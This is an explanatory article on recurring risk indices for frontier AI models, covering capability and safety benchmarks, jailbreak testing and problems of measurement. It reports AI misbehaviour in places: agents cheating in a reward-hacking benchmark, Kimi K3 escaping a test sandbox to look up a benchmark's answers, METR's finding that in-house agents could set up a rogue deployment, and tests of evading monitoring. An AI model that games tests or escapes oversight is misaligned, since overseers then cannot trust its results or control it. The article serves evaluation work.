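# Recurring Risk Indices for Frontier AI Models

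## What a per-model risk index is

A per-model risk index is a number that summarises how dangerous an AI model appears to be in one field of possible harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The index's publisher runs the same tests on each new leading model and publishes the scores side by side, so that readers can compare models and follow the scores over time. The fullest example comes from Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing that runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI gives each model a Capability Score for skills that could cause harm and a Safety Score for how reliably the model refuses harmful requests or behaves well. It then combines them into a Risk Index, which is higher for models that are more capable and less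 safe.

In that first report, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a low Risk Index in biology despite its high capability. At its high setting, it scored 71.5 on LAB-Bench SeqQA, a test of how well a model understands DNA and protein sequences. That was the top score of any model, compared with 79 for human experts. Its Risk Index was low because the GPT family also did well on StrongReject, in which testers try 31 methods of talking a model out of its refusals. Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 throughout. Concordia AI found the GPT family's indices consistently low in every domain it tracks. A weaker model that answers most harmful questions can therefore have a higher Risk Index than a stronger model that refuses them.

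Other publishers leave out the capability half. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 2.9% for biological misuse in a report of 17 November 2026. This means a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of breaking through the model's defences. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was at 6.2% a day later. Gemini's defences therefore failed about twice as often, but the figures don't measure how useful either model's help would have been.

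### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. Researchers mostly test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so they can give many models the same test.

A benchmark can measure capability, which is what a model is able to do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark measures propensity. Testers give AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and count the runs in which the agent cheats to finish. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. Since both models cheated in some runs, both are able to, and the gap between them is in propensity. The distinction matters for an index because training can change a model's propensities without changing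 its capabilities.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some safeguards into the model itself, mainly by training it to refuse. They put others around it, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that a user writes to make the model ignore its safeguards.

Where the safeguards sit matters a great deal for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People often call these models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Someone who runs a downloaded model bypasses the developer's filters, so only the refusal training is left, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can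 undo that. The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing it. Tse and colleagues conclude that assessors should judge an open-weight model by the most that a skilled and well-funded user could get out of it. Testing the model only as released can miss what such a user could do by modifying it.

Open-weight models are also close enough to the frontier for this to matter in practice. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported this estimate and the institute's earlier figure of six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on the institute's cyber ranges, which are long simulated attacks.

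### Four domains of harm

Concordia AI tracks cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The first three are risks that a person will use the model to do harm.

The worry about cyber offence is that attackers will use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, places sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure at the severe end of this risk. Defenders need many of the same skills, since they have to find a flaw before they can repair it, so a high capability score in this domain is not bad news in itself.

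The fear about biology is that a model could guide someone with little training through steps that used to need an expert. Anthropic's tests check whether a model can help people with low expertise do the core work of making a biological threat. Chemical weapons raise a similar worry, and the Frontier Model Forum puts chemical and biological threats in one class with radiological and nuclear ones. Chemistry and biology are still worth scoring separately because a pathogen, unlike a chemical agent, can spread by itself after release, so the worst outcomes differ greatly in scale.

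Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. It does not require a malicious user. The Frontier Model Forum's version includes systems that could repeatedly improve themselves. Loss of control is the hardest of the four domains to test directly, and part of Concordia AI's evidence is an indirect measure, the honesty benchmark MASK, used because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Dishonesty on MASK is a plausible early warning, though a model could be honest in conversation and still be hard to control when it works alone for hours.

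Publishers divide risks into different domains, so two publishers can both call a model low-risk and mean different things. Gray Swan's list of catastrophic risks includes chemical, biological and loss-of-control areas, as well as harmful manipulation, which Concordia AI's platform did not score at its launch. The list does not include cyber offence, though Gray Swan has a "security" area under general risks.

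### The gap the indices fill

Developers already test their own models for dangerous abilities, and the more careful ones publish the results. Concordia AI argued for a separate platform on the grounds that these self-assessments "lack standardization and independent verification" and that occasional tests by outsiders do not track change over time.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledged in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) that evaluations differed substantially in method, purpose and terminology. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a comparison of developers from late 2025, gives an example. Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, which is good practice. But it concentrated on biological risk and neither ran nor commissioned any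 evaluation of chemical risk, so there was no Anthropic figure for ranking Claude against a rival on chemical weapons.

Many models have no self-assessment to compare. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main counts. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of the models, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

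The share could well be higher than 3.6% for the most capable recent models. The 857 models that nine companies released in under six years must include many small or minor releases, and some date from a time when hardly anyone published such tests. The companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. Even so, 31 results spread over several years and nine companies are far too few to support a comparison, and only the nine results published by launch day could have helped a user decide whether to adopt a model when it appeared.

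There is a fair amount of outside testing, but it has a different weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers for a single developer, including British and American government institutes and the nonprofit evaluator METR. Each covered its own area, such as biology, network attacks or deception. The evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed their text, and the company could ask for cuts.

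Government testers have more freedom to publish, and they often go deeper than any index does. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote 21 pages on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it divided the work of building a software exploit into milestones and counted the tasks in which the model reached each one. It ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 in cyber capability. But CAISI chooses which models to examine and when, so readers cannot get a trend for all developers from its reports.

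An index gives up much of that depth to cover more models and repeat the assessment over time. Because Concordia AI gives every model the same tests, it could report that the highest biological Risk Index on record had risen 38% in a year. Separate assessments that each used different tests would not support that comparison.

### Who publishes them

The four main publishers are different sorts of organisation, and each has ties that a reader should know about.

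Concordia AI calls itself a mission-driven, independent social enterprise, a term that covers both grant-funded organisations and those that sell services, so its funding source is unclear from the description. Its founder was an investment banker before turning to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). The organisation also works closely with people in the field it monitors. It wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, and an earlier, more general framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its reports are named after quarters but do not appear at regular quarterly intervals. The report for the first quarter of 2026 appeared on 29 May, two months after the quarter ended, according to the archive of its newsletter, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and an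 account of the updated indices on 12 August.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit funded by grants and donations, publishes a standing leaderboard, the AI Dashboard, instead of dated reports. When the dashboard launched in late 2025, the centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* described separate rankings for text, vision and risk. The risk ranking is an average over six tests of high-risk behaviour. It is also called the "Risk Index", so it can be confused with Concordia AI's. The centre publicly criticises Anthropic, whose models it scores. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the centre led a public statement on Anthropic's risk-taking, which came out the day before the company's stock market launch in November 2026 and has more than 1,000 signatories. Running the same tests on every model limits how far such opinions can affect a score, though someone still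 has to choose the tests.

Gray Swan is a private company, and its commercial interest is the most direct of the four. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises the company's testing to the same laboratories whose models it scores in public. The investor's page at f4.fund also lists businesses that deploy AI as customers. Gray Swan has a published independence policy. It keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also means that outsiders cannot check the questions. The company updates its tracker more often than the others publish. Five of its 78 model reports date from 10 to 18 November 2026, and it logged further changes on 2 December. It also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money, and it draws on their attacks for its own tests.

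The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute with Chinese government backing that also trains its own models. It publishes long technical reports at intervals. AI45Lab, the site that carries this work, lists a risk management framework, a report on applying it and a later safety report numbered F1.5. For each risk, the laboratory places models in a green, yellow or red zone according to whether they have crossed set warning lines. It does not combine these results into a single figure, so its work is the least index-like of the four, although its reports cover many of the same topics as Concordia AI's platform.

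### Scorecards, trend reports and forecasts

Several other publications resemble per-model indices but measure something else. Company scorecards, for example, grade the developer. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers marked nine companies on 37 indicators, relying largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains. The institute also sent out a survey, which four of the nine companies did not answer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, has a narrower scope. It rates twelve documents in which companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risk, using 65 weighted criteria. Neither scorecard is designed to measure a particular model's danger, and a company with excellent safety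 documents can still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

Government trend reports follow the frontier as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, plots the best result so far in each field. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time by the time of the report. That curve shows how fast the skill is spreading among leading models, but not which of them would refuse to use it for an attacker.

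Catastrophe forecasts give the probability of events in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which a group of AI models estimate every week how likely various disasters are. Each model searches the web independently and produces a probability with a short explanation. The institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), cites human experts who put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Events can in principle show that such forecasts are badly calibrated. A Risk Index is not a probability. If a model's index doubles, its test results have changed on Concordia AI's scale, which does not necessarily mean that a disaster has become twice as likely.

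## How dangerous capabilities are measured

Every Risk Index starts with tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a useful example for this half of Concordia AI's platform. It had the top score on one of the biology tests in the first report, and a US government body got a very different result when it ran one of the platform's hacking tests on the model.

### Choosing a model and a way to run it

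Concordia AI groups the models of the 15 developers on its platform into families such as GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok, so that readers can follow successive releases from one company. GPT-5, for example, was added to the GPT family. The choice of models matters most for the trend figures, which use the highest score that any model has reached so far. Leaving out one very strong model could therefore make a year's curve look flat. Weaker models don't affect that curve, but leaving out a dozen of them would change any finding about the share of models that refuse harmful requests.

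The platform lists the model as "GPT-5 (high)", where "high" is the reasoning setting. Reasoning models like GPT-5 write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often set how much they reason. More steps cost more and usually give better answers to hard questions. Concordia AI found that reasoning models scored far higher on capability than models that answer straight away, so a tester who picks a low setting can make a dangerous model look harmless. The high setting makes sense for a risk index because an attacker can choose it too.

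The tester then needs access to the model. Outsiders normally reach a closed model through its API, the paid connection that programmers use to build the model into their own software. They get whatever version the company is running, along with any filters around it. Testers have more control over an open-weight model because they can download a fixed copy and run it themselves. Many instead rent a copy from a hosting company, and hosted copies vary in quality. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, publishes a tool for checking hosted copies called the Kimi Vendor Verifier.

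Hacking tests, unlike multiple-choice ones, generally require giving the model a computer. In an example from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic puts the model in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the outside world, with a command line, a code editor and the standard tools of professional security testers. For longer exercises, Anthropic uses simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. A program called a scaffold or harness passes the model's commands to the computer and the results back to the model. A poor scaffold can stop a model from finishing tasks it could otherwise solve.

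The number of attempts also has a large effect on the measured score. If a model solves a hacking task in 40% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.4)^*k*, or 78% for three attempts. Two testers could therefore publish 40% and 78% for the same model on the same task, and both would be right. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit worked and try again if it didn't. It is harder to defend for a biology question, where a user without training could not tell which of three answers was correct.

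Small differences in set-up can change a score even when the test is a plain list of questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many public benchmarks, tested one model 16 times and got an average score of 0.55, with a margin of 0.03. This did not match the scores others had reported. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers.

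Some of this does little harm to an index if the test conditions are the same for every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists relative capability assessment, in which testers compare a new model with models they have already evaluated, as a common practice among developers. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model whose risk they think they understand, they infer that it is probably no more dangerous. That inference is sound only if the lower scores reflect lower ability, and several of the problems described below make scores an unreliable measure of ability.

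### The capability benchmarks

Seven capability benchmarks appear in the headline findings of Concordia AI's first report. Three test cyber offence, three test biology and one tests chemistry.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Human reference | Best result in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer multiple-choice questions | None | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Write an input that triggers a flaw in a small program | None | 91.7 |
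| CyBench | Use a computer to break into a practice system | Time taken by the fastest human team | 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Find the mistake in a laboratory protocol | Experts, about 38 | Four models above the experts |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences | Experts, 79 | 71.5 |
| LAB-Bench CloningScenarios | Answer multiple-choice questions about multi-step cloning work | Experts, about 60 | Two models above the experts |
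| WMDP-Chem | Answer multiple-choice questions | None | Little variation between models |

The Center for AI Safety, which also publishes the AI Dashboard, built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) in 2024 with Scale AI and a group of academic specialists. The cyber part has 1,987 questions about things an attacker would need to know, such as how to probe a network or what a piece of code will do. Each question has four options, and the score is the percentage of right answers. The test leaves out the most sensitive material, so its questions cover closely related knowledge instead.

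A model that picked options at random would score 25 on WMDP, so high scores slightly overstate how much a model knows. A model that knew 84% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 88.0.

CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit comes from a suite of security tests that Meta published, also in 2024. The model reads the source code of a short program with a flaw and writes an input meant to trigger it. A script runs the program on that input and checks the result, giving partial credit for partial progress. The test therefore measures what the model can do, not just what it knows. The programs are much smaller than commercial software, though, so a model that does well on them may still struggle with a codebase of millions of lines.

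CyBench is the most demanding of the three. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The model works as an agent, typing commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Marking is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. The human measure of a task's difficulty is the fastest team's time in the original competition, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so the top score of 40.0 corresponds to 16 solved tasks. With so few tasks, chance alone gives a score like that a standard error of nearly eight points, so small gaps between models mean very little.

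In biology, BioLP-Bench comes closest to laboratory work. It uses published protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, each altered to include a mistake that would make the experiment fail and some harmless changes. The model must describe the mistake in its own words, and a second AI model compares its answer with the correct one. Human experts found only about 38% of the mistakes, so a model can outscore them and still miss more than half. A high score still matters, because spotting why a procedure will fail is the kind of help a novice would otherwise need from a specialist.

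SeqQA and CloningScenarios are part of LAB-Bench, a larger collection from FutureHouse, an American nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology. SeqQA asks routine questions about sequences, such as what protein a stretch of DNA codes for. CloningScenarios asks about longer pieces of work in which a biologist combines DNA from different sources, and each question might take a trained person ten minutes or more. The human experts could search the internet and use DNA software, while the models in FutureHouse's original study worked from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on SeqQA and the experts scored 79, so GPT-5's score may understate what a user could get from it with the same software.

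CloningScenarios has only about 40 questions, so at a score of 60 the standard error is close to eight points, and a model could beat the experts by five points through luck. Concordia AI named Claude Sonnet 4.5 Reasoning as one of the two models that did better than the experts. That result would be more convincing if the margin were given with it.

WMDP-Chem has 408 questions, in the same format as the cyber part, on how people obtain, make, purify and detect hazardous compounds. It is the only test of chemistry capability in the headline findings. The scores show that models have a lot of relevant chemistry knowledge, but not how they compare with a chemist, because the test has no expert score.

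### What stands for capability in loss of control

Loss of control is harder to turn into a list of tasks, because the harm would come from what the model does on its own. The only loss-of-control benchmark in Concordia AI's headline findings is the honesty test MASK, which is in the safety half of the index.

TakeOverBench, a website that collects the best known results on tests related to AI takeover, shows how researchers test for dangerous capabilities. One of its categories is situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell a test from real use. The highest recorded score in this category was 85%, by Claude Opus 4.5. Another category is self-proliferation, which covers skills such as breaking out of a local environment and evading monitoring. The reasoning behind both is that a model without these skills could not evade its operators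 even if it had some tendency to try.

Many of the skills these tests measure also make a model useful. An agent that manages a company's servers, for example, has to know where it is running and what access it has. A capability score based on such tests will therefore probably rise with nearly every general improvement, even if the model is no harder to control.

Results on these tests also go out of date quickly. TakeOverBench's best result for persuasion was 60%, by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the entry had gone 13 months without an update. Much stronger models had since appeared, so the figure mostly reflected a lack of reported results for them. A recurring index avoids this problem if its publisher runs every test on every new model, which is one of the better arguments for having one.

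### Knowledge and practical skill

Only the cyber tests require the model to produce something that works. A tester can safely build a vulnerable system, let the model attack it and have a script check the outcome. No equivalent test is safe for a pathogen or a nerve agent. Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes are possible, but they need people, equipment and weeks of time, so few publishers could repeat them for every release.

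Biology capabilities are therefore measured with written questions, some of which are fairly close to practical work. BioLP-Bench and CloningScenarios require the model to reason about a procedure, whereas WMDP-Chem mostly tests whether it knows facts. The capability evidence for chemistry depends more on tests of knowledge than the evidence for any other domain, so chemistry scores deserve the most caution.

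The UK AISI, which tests models for the British government, warns that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give. It also tests whether models can write protocols and troubleshoot experiments, and reports considerable progress on both over two years. Since these practical skills are improving too, a high knowledge score is some evidence of practical ability. But it is weaker evidence than a direct test, because a model can correctly explain how a reaction works and still give bad advice when the reaction goes wrong.

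In cyber offence, testers have gone much further than the three benchmarks in Concordia AI's first report. The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so it can separate models that would all fail a pass-or-fail test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored well below them and had no success at the hardest levels. A knowledge test could easily miss a gap like that, since models from every country are trained on much the same security textbooks.

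### Saturated tests and leaked questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. WMDP-Cyber and the Meta exploitation test were both close to this point in the first report, with top scores of 88.0 and 91.7. Even a model far better at hacking than the current leader could add at most 12 points on the first and about eight on the second. The practical ceiling could be lower than 100, since large question sets usually contain some faulty items. Saturation makes an index understate progress among the most capable models, where the risk is greatest, so weaker models seem to close the gap as their scores rise.

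WMDP-Chem shows that saturation can be hard to recognise from total scores alone. Concordia AI found little variation between models and only slight improvement over the year. These scores could mean that the models know about equal amounts of chemistry, or that the test contains many questions that all of them can answer and a few that none of them can. These explanations have quite different implications for risk.

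The problem of models outgrowing tests is worst in cyber offence. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's yearly AI Index that models max out, within months, tests designed to stay hard for years. Axios also reports on new tests from several companies, including Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with OpenAI and Anthropic. In late June, Irregular released a benchmark of attack skills such as running code on someone else's machine and reaching a restricted network. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes giving models real systems to attack. One model combined several weaknesses in a mobile device into a new chain of attack and accessed private information. Irregular is reporting such findings to the manufacturers.

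Tests on real systems make trends harder to measure because once a manufacturer repairs the flaw, the next model faces a different task. Irregular itself says that controlled benchmarks remain essential because testers can repeat them and score them objectively. But an index publisher eventually has to replace saturated tests, and each replacement makes old and new scores harder to compare.

Concordia AI reported a "severalfold" rise in risk indices in the headline of its August update, whereas the increases in its first report ranged from 17% to 50% over a year. More capable models can produce a jump that large, but so can new tests or a new formula. Capability Scores from version 2.0 of Concordia AI's platform are comparable with those from 2025 only if it has rescored the older models under the new rules.

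Test questions that leak into training data inflate scores. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can download the WMDP questions and answers. CyBench is exposed too, because its challenges come from hacking competitions and competitors often publish their solutions. A model that has seen these answers may recall them instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without any intent to cheat.

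Some benchmarks include safeguards against models memorising the answers. Meta's exploitation test uses randomly generated programs, so there is no fixed answer to memorise, and FutureHouse kept about a fifth of LAB-Bench private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. But only someone with the private questions can run this check, and an outside index publisher normally has just the public set.

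Models that can use the internet can look up a test's answers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox and went online to find a benchmark's answers. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that when Moonshot AI compared its next model with rivals on a financial analysis test, it gave zero to rivals' runs that had looked up the reference answers. Maier considers the rule reasonable but notes that the company applying it also benefited from it. Escaping a sandbox is itself a dangerous skill, so a tester who gives zero to a run in which a model escapes records less capability when the model has shown more.

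### Refusals and weak elicitation

On a multiple-choice test, a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. The safest models can therefore look less capable than they are, particularly in biology, where developers train them hardest to refuse. This error matters more in a two-part index than in an ordinary ranking, because the same refusals can lower a model's Capability Score and raise its Safety Score.

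Results from Anzen Research (2026), a small auditing group, may show this happening. The group gave a handful of models WMDP-bio, the biology part of WMDP, and a cybersecurity quiz called CyberMetric-2000. It then fitted a Rasch model, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came last on both tests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored close to the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro.

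That order is unlikely to reflect the models' actual ability. Refusals may plausibly explain Claude's place on the biology test, but they are a less convincing explanation for its place on a general security quiz. Saturation probably contributed too, since Anzen Research found that many questions were nearly too easy for its whole panel, so the order depended on only a few questions. An index that relied on these two tests would have rated an advanced model as the least capable of the group.

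Testers can reduce the effect of refusals on scores by counting them separately from wrong answers, or by rewording questions to sound less alarming. The cleanest solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, but outsiders can rarely get one. Refusals don't seem to affect every test or every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on CloningScenarios, whose questions resemble ordinary laboratory work. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without refusing.

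Weak elicitation is probably a bigger source of error. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools, more time or more attempts. GPT-5's results on CyBench are a striking example. No model in Concordia AI's first report scored above 40.0, but GPT-5 scored 73.5 when CAISI ran the benchmark for its evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

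| Model, as tested by CAISI | CyBench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The two sets of figures may not be comparable. A score of 73.5 isn't a whole number of tasks out of 40, so CAISI must have averaged several runs or used a different selection of tasks. Even so, a gap of more than 33 points on a benchmark of the same name is too large to be due to chance. Most likely, CAISI gave the models a better scaffold or let them do more work on each task. If so, the CyBench figures in the first report reflect Concordia AI's set-up as well as the models, and are a lower limit on what the models could do.

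There is little reason to expect weak elicitation to lower every model's score by the same proportion, which would at least preserve the ranking. A strong agent loses more than a weak one when a tester cuts it off after a few steps, because the weak one would have got stuck anyway. In CAISI's results, GPT-5 scores 33.5 points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking. In a set-up where no model scores above 40, a lead that large would be possible only if the weaker model scored 6.5 or less.

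CAISI's second cyber test, CVE-Bench, measures how well models exploit real, publicly catalogued flaws in web software. Claude Opus 4 scores far below GPT-5 on CyBench but slightly above it on CVE-Bench. If a publisher used only one of these tests, its choice would determine which model appeared to be the better hacker.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Concordia AI can only score models it can access, and in 2026 it could not access some of the most capable ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes two cases from that summer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June while continuing to offer Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards, privately to trusted organisations. Three days later the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity, and users did not regain access until 1 July. The government also limited access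 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

A tester with only public access would have had to test Fable 5 with its safeguards in place. If those safeguards blocked hacking questions, the test would measure only what the protected product could do, while organisations with access to Mythos could use more of the underlying skill. Testing the public version is a reasonable way to assess the risk that members of the public will misuse a model. It is a poor guide to the risk if someone steals the unprotected version or finds a new jailbreak.

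Testing only public models is a more serious limitation when measuring loss-of-control risk. Developers use their strongest models internally first, often with access to valuable systems, so the danger can begin before release. For its *Progress Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had what it called unprecedented access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged it plausible that the agents these developers were using in-house could set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run on their own without human knowledge, and that they might have a reason to try. An index based on public models could not have supported that finding, whatever benchmarks it used. But METR needed the companies' cooperation, which no publisher can count on every quarter.

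### When a safety measure looks like lower capability

Safety measures can target a model's skills as well as its behaviour, although the division between capability and safety assumes that they leave skills alone. Moonshot AI took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that carries out tasks. Hacking ability rose as the post-training grew. According to Maier, the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the exercises the model practised on. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

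Moonshot AI then measured the effect on an internal test of exploit writing. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and succeeds if it makes the program run code the attacker chose. A version that kept the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash 85.7%.

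In a two-part index, this measure would lower the Capability Score. The Safety Score might not change, since removing training data does not teach a model to refuse anything. A reader who looked only at safety results could conclude that Moonshot AI had done nothing about hacking, although it had chosen one of the few measures that might still work after the weights are released. Users would have to find suitable material and train the model on it to restore a missing skill, which is likely to take more effort than undoing refusal training.

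The measure also had only a modest effect. It doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but a model that writes working exploits for four in five of these flaws is still a powerful tool for an attacker. More attempts would narrow the difference, and someone who has downloaded the weights can make as many as they can pay for. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the two results would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% on a single attempt, and both versions would solve more than 99% of the tasks within ten attempts. This calculation exaggerates how far the gap would close, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the released version would probably never solve some of them.

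Moonshot AI defends the release by saying that it did not want open weights to push the limits of AI's abilities in cyber offence, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. An index could test this comparison by using the same cyber tests on all of these models, which is a good use for a Capability Score. The index could not measure the effect of removing the data, because only Moonshot AI has the version that scored 90.5%. It would show only a steep rise in hacking ability from one Kimi model to the next, such as from 33.3% to 81%.

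## How safeguards and model behaviour are measured

Few developers deliberately weaken a model's skills, as Moonshot AI did. Most rely on refusal training and filters to keep a capable model from giving harmful help. The safety half of Concordia AI's platform tests how well those defences work and how the model behaves. The main safety findings in its first report came from five benchmarks, scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. Concordia AI mostly summarised the results by counting the models that scored above 80, although an 80 means different things on different tests.

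| Benchmark | What the model should do | What a score of 80 means | Models above 80 | Weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refuse harmful biology questions | It refused 80% of them | 40% | 35% scored below 50 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refuse harmful biology requests in technical language | It refused 80% of them | 15% | 35% scored below 20 |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refuse harmful chemistry requests in technical language | It refused 80% of them | 30% | 25% scored below 40 |
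| StrongReject | Give no useful help under 31 jailbreak methods | Its answers were on average a fifth as harmful as they could be | 40% | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Tell the truth under pressure to lie | It lied in 20% of cases | Four models | 30% scored below 50 |

None of the five focuses on hacking. Refusal tests for it are hard to write because defenders and attackers often send the same request, so it isn't clear that a model should refuse.

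### Refusing harmful questions

SciKnowEval, built by researchers at Zhejiang University, mainly tests scientific knowledge. It also includes harmful questions that a model should refuse, and Concordia AI uses the ones on biology. Testers ask each question without disguising it and count the refusals, so a model that scores 80 has answered one harmful question in five.

SOSBench contains 3,000 requests, 500 in each of six scientific fields, written with the help of language models and based on laws and regulations on dangerous materials and activities. An AI judge checks each response for harmful content. A model that scores 80 on the full biology set has given harmful answers to 100 requests.

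In the biology tests, 40% of models scored above 80 on SciKnowEval, but only 15% of the same group did on SOSBench-Bio, where more than a third answered over four-fifths of the requests. A plausible reason is that SOSBench requests use specialist vocabulary, and a model that has learned to refuse alarming words may not recognise the same intention in a technical sentence. If so, SciKnowEval measures protection against naive users, while SOSBench measures protection against people who know the field, who are rarer but could do more with an answer.

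Both tests count any harmful answer as a failure, even if it wouldn't work. A weak model that gets the science wrong therefore loses as many points as a strong model that gets it right. This is acceptable in a two-part index because the capability half should show which models' harmful answers would work.

A model that refused every biology question would score 100 on SOSBench-Bio but be useless to a biology student. Scale Labs' own benchmark, FORTRESS, addresses this by pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and measuring how often the model refuses the harmless one. Without a check like that, an index cannot distinguish a model that refuses only dangerous requests from one that avoids the whole subject.

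### Resisting known jailbreaks

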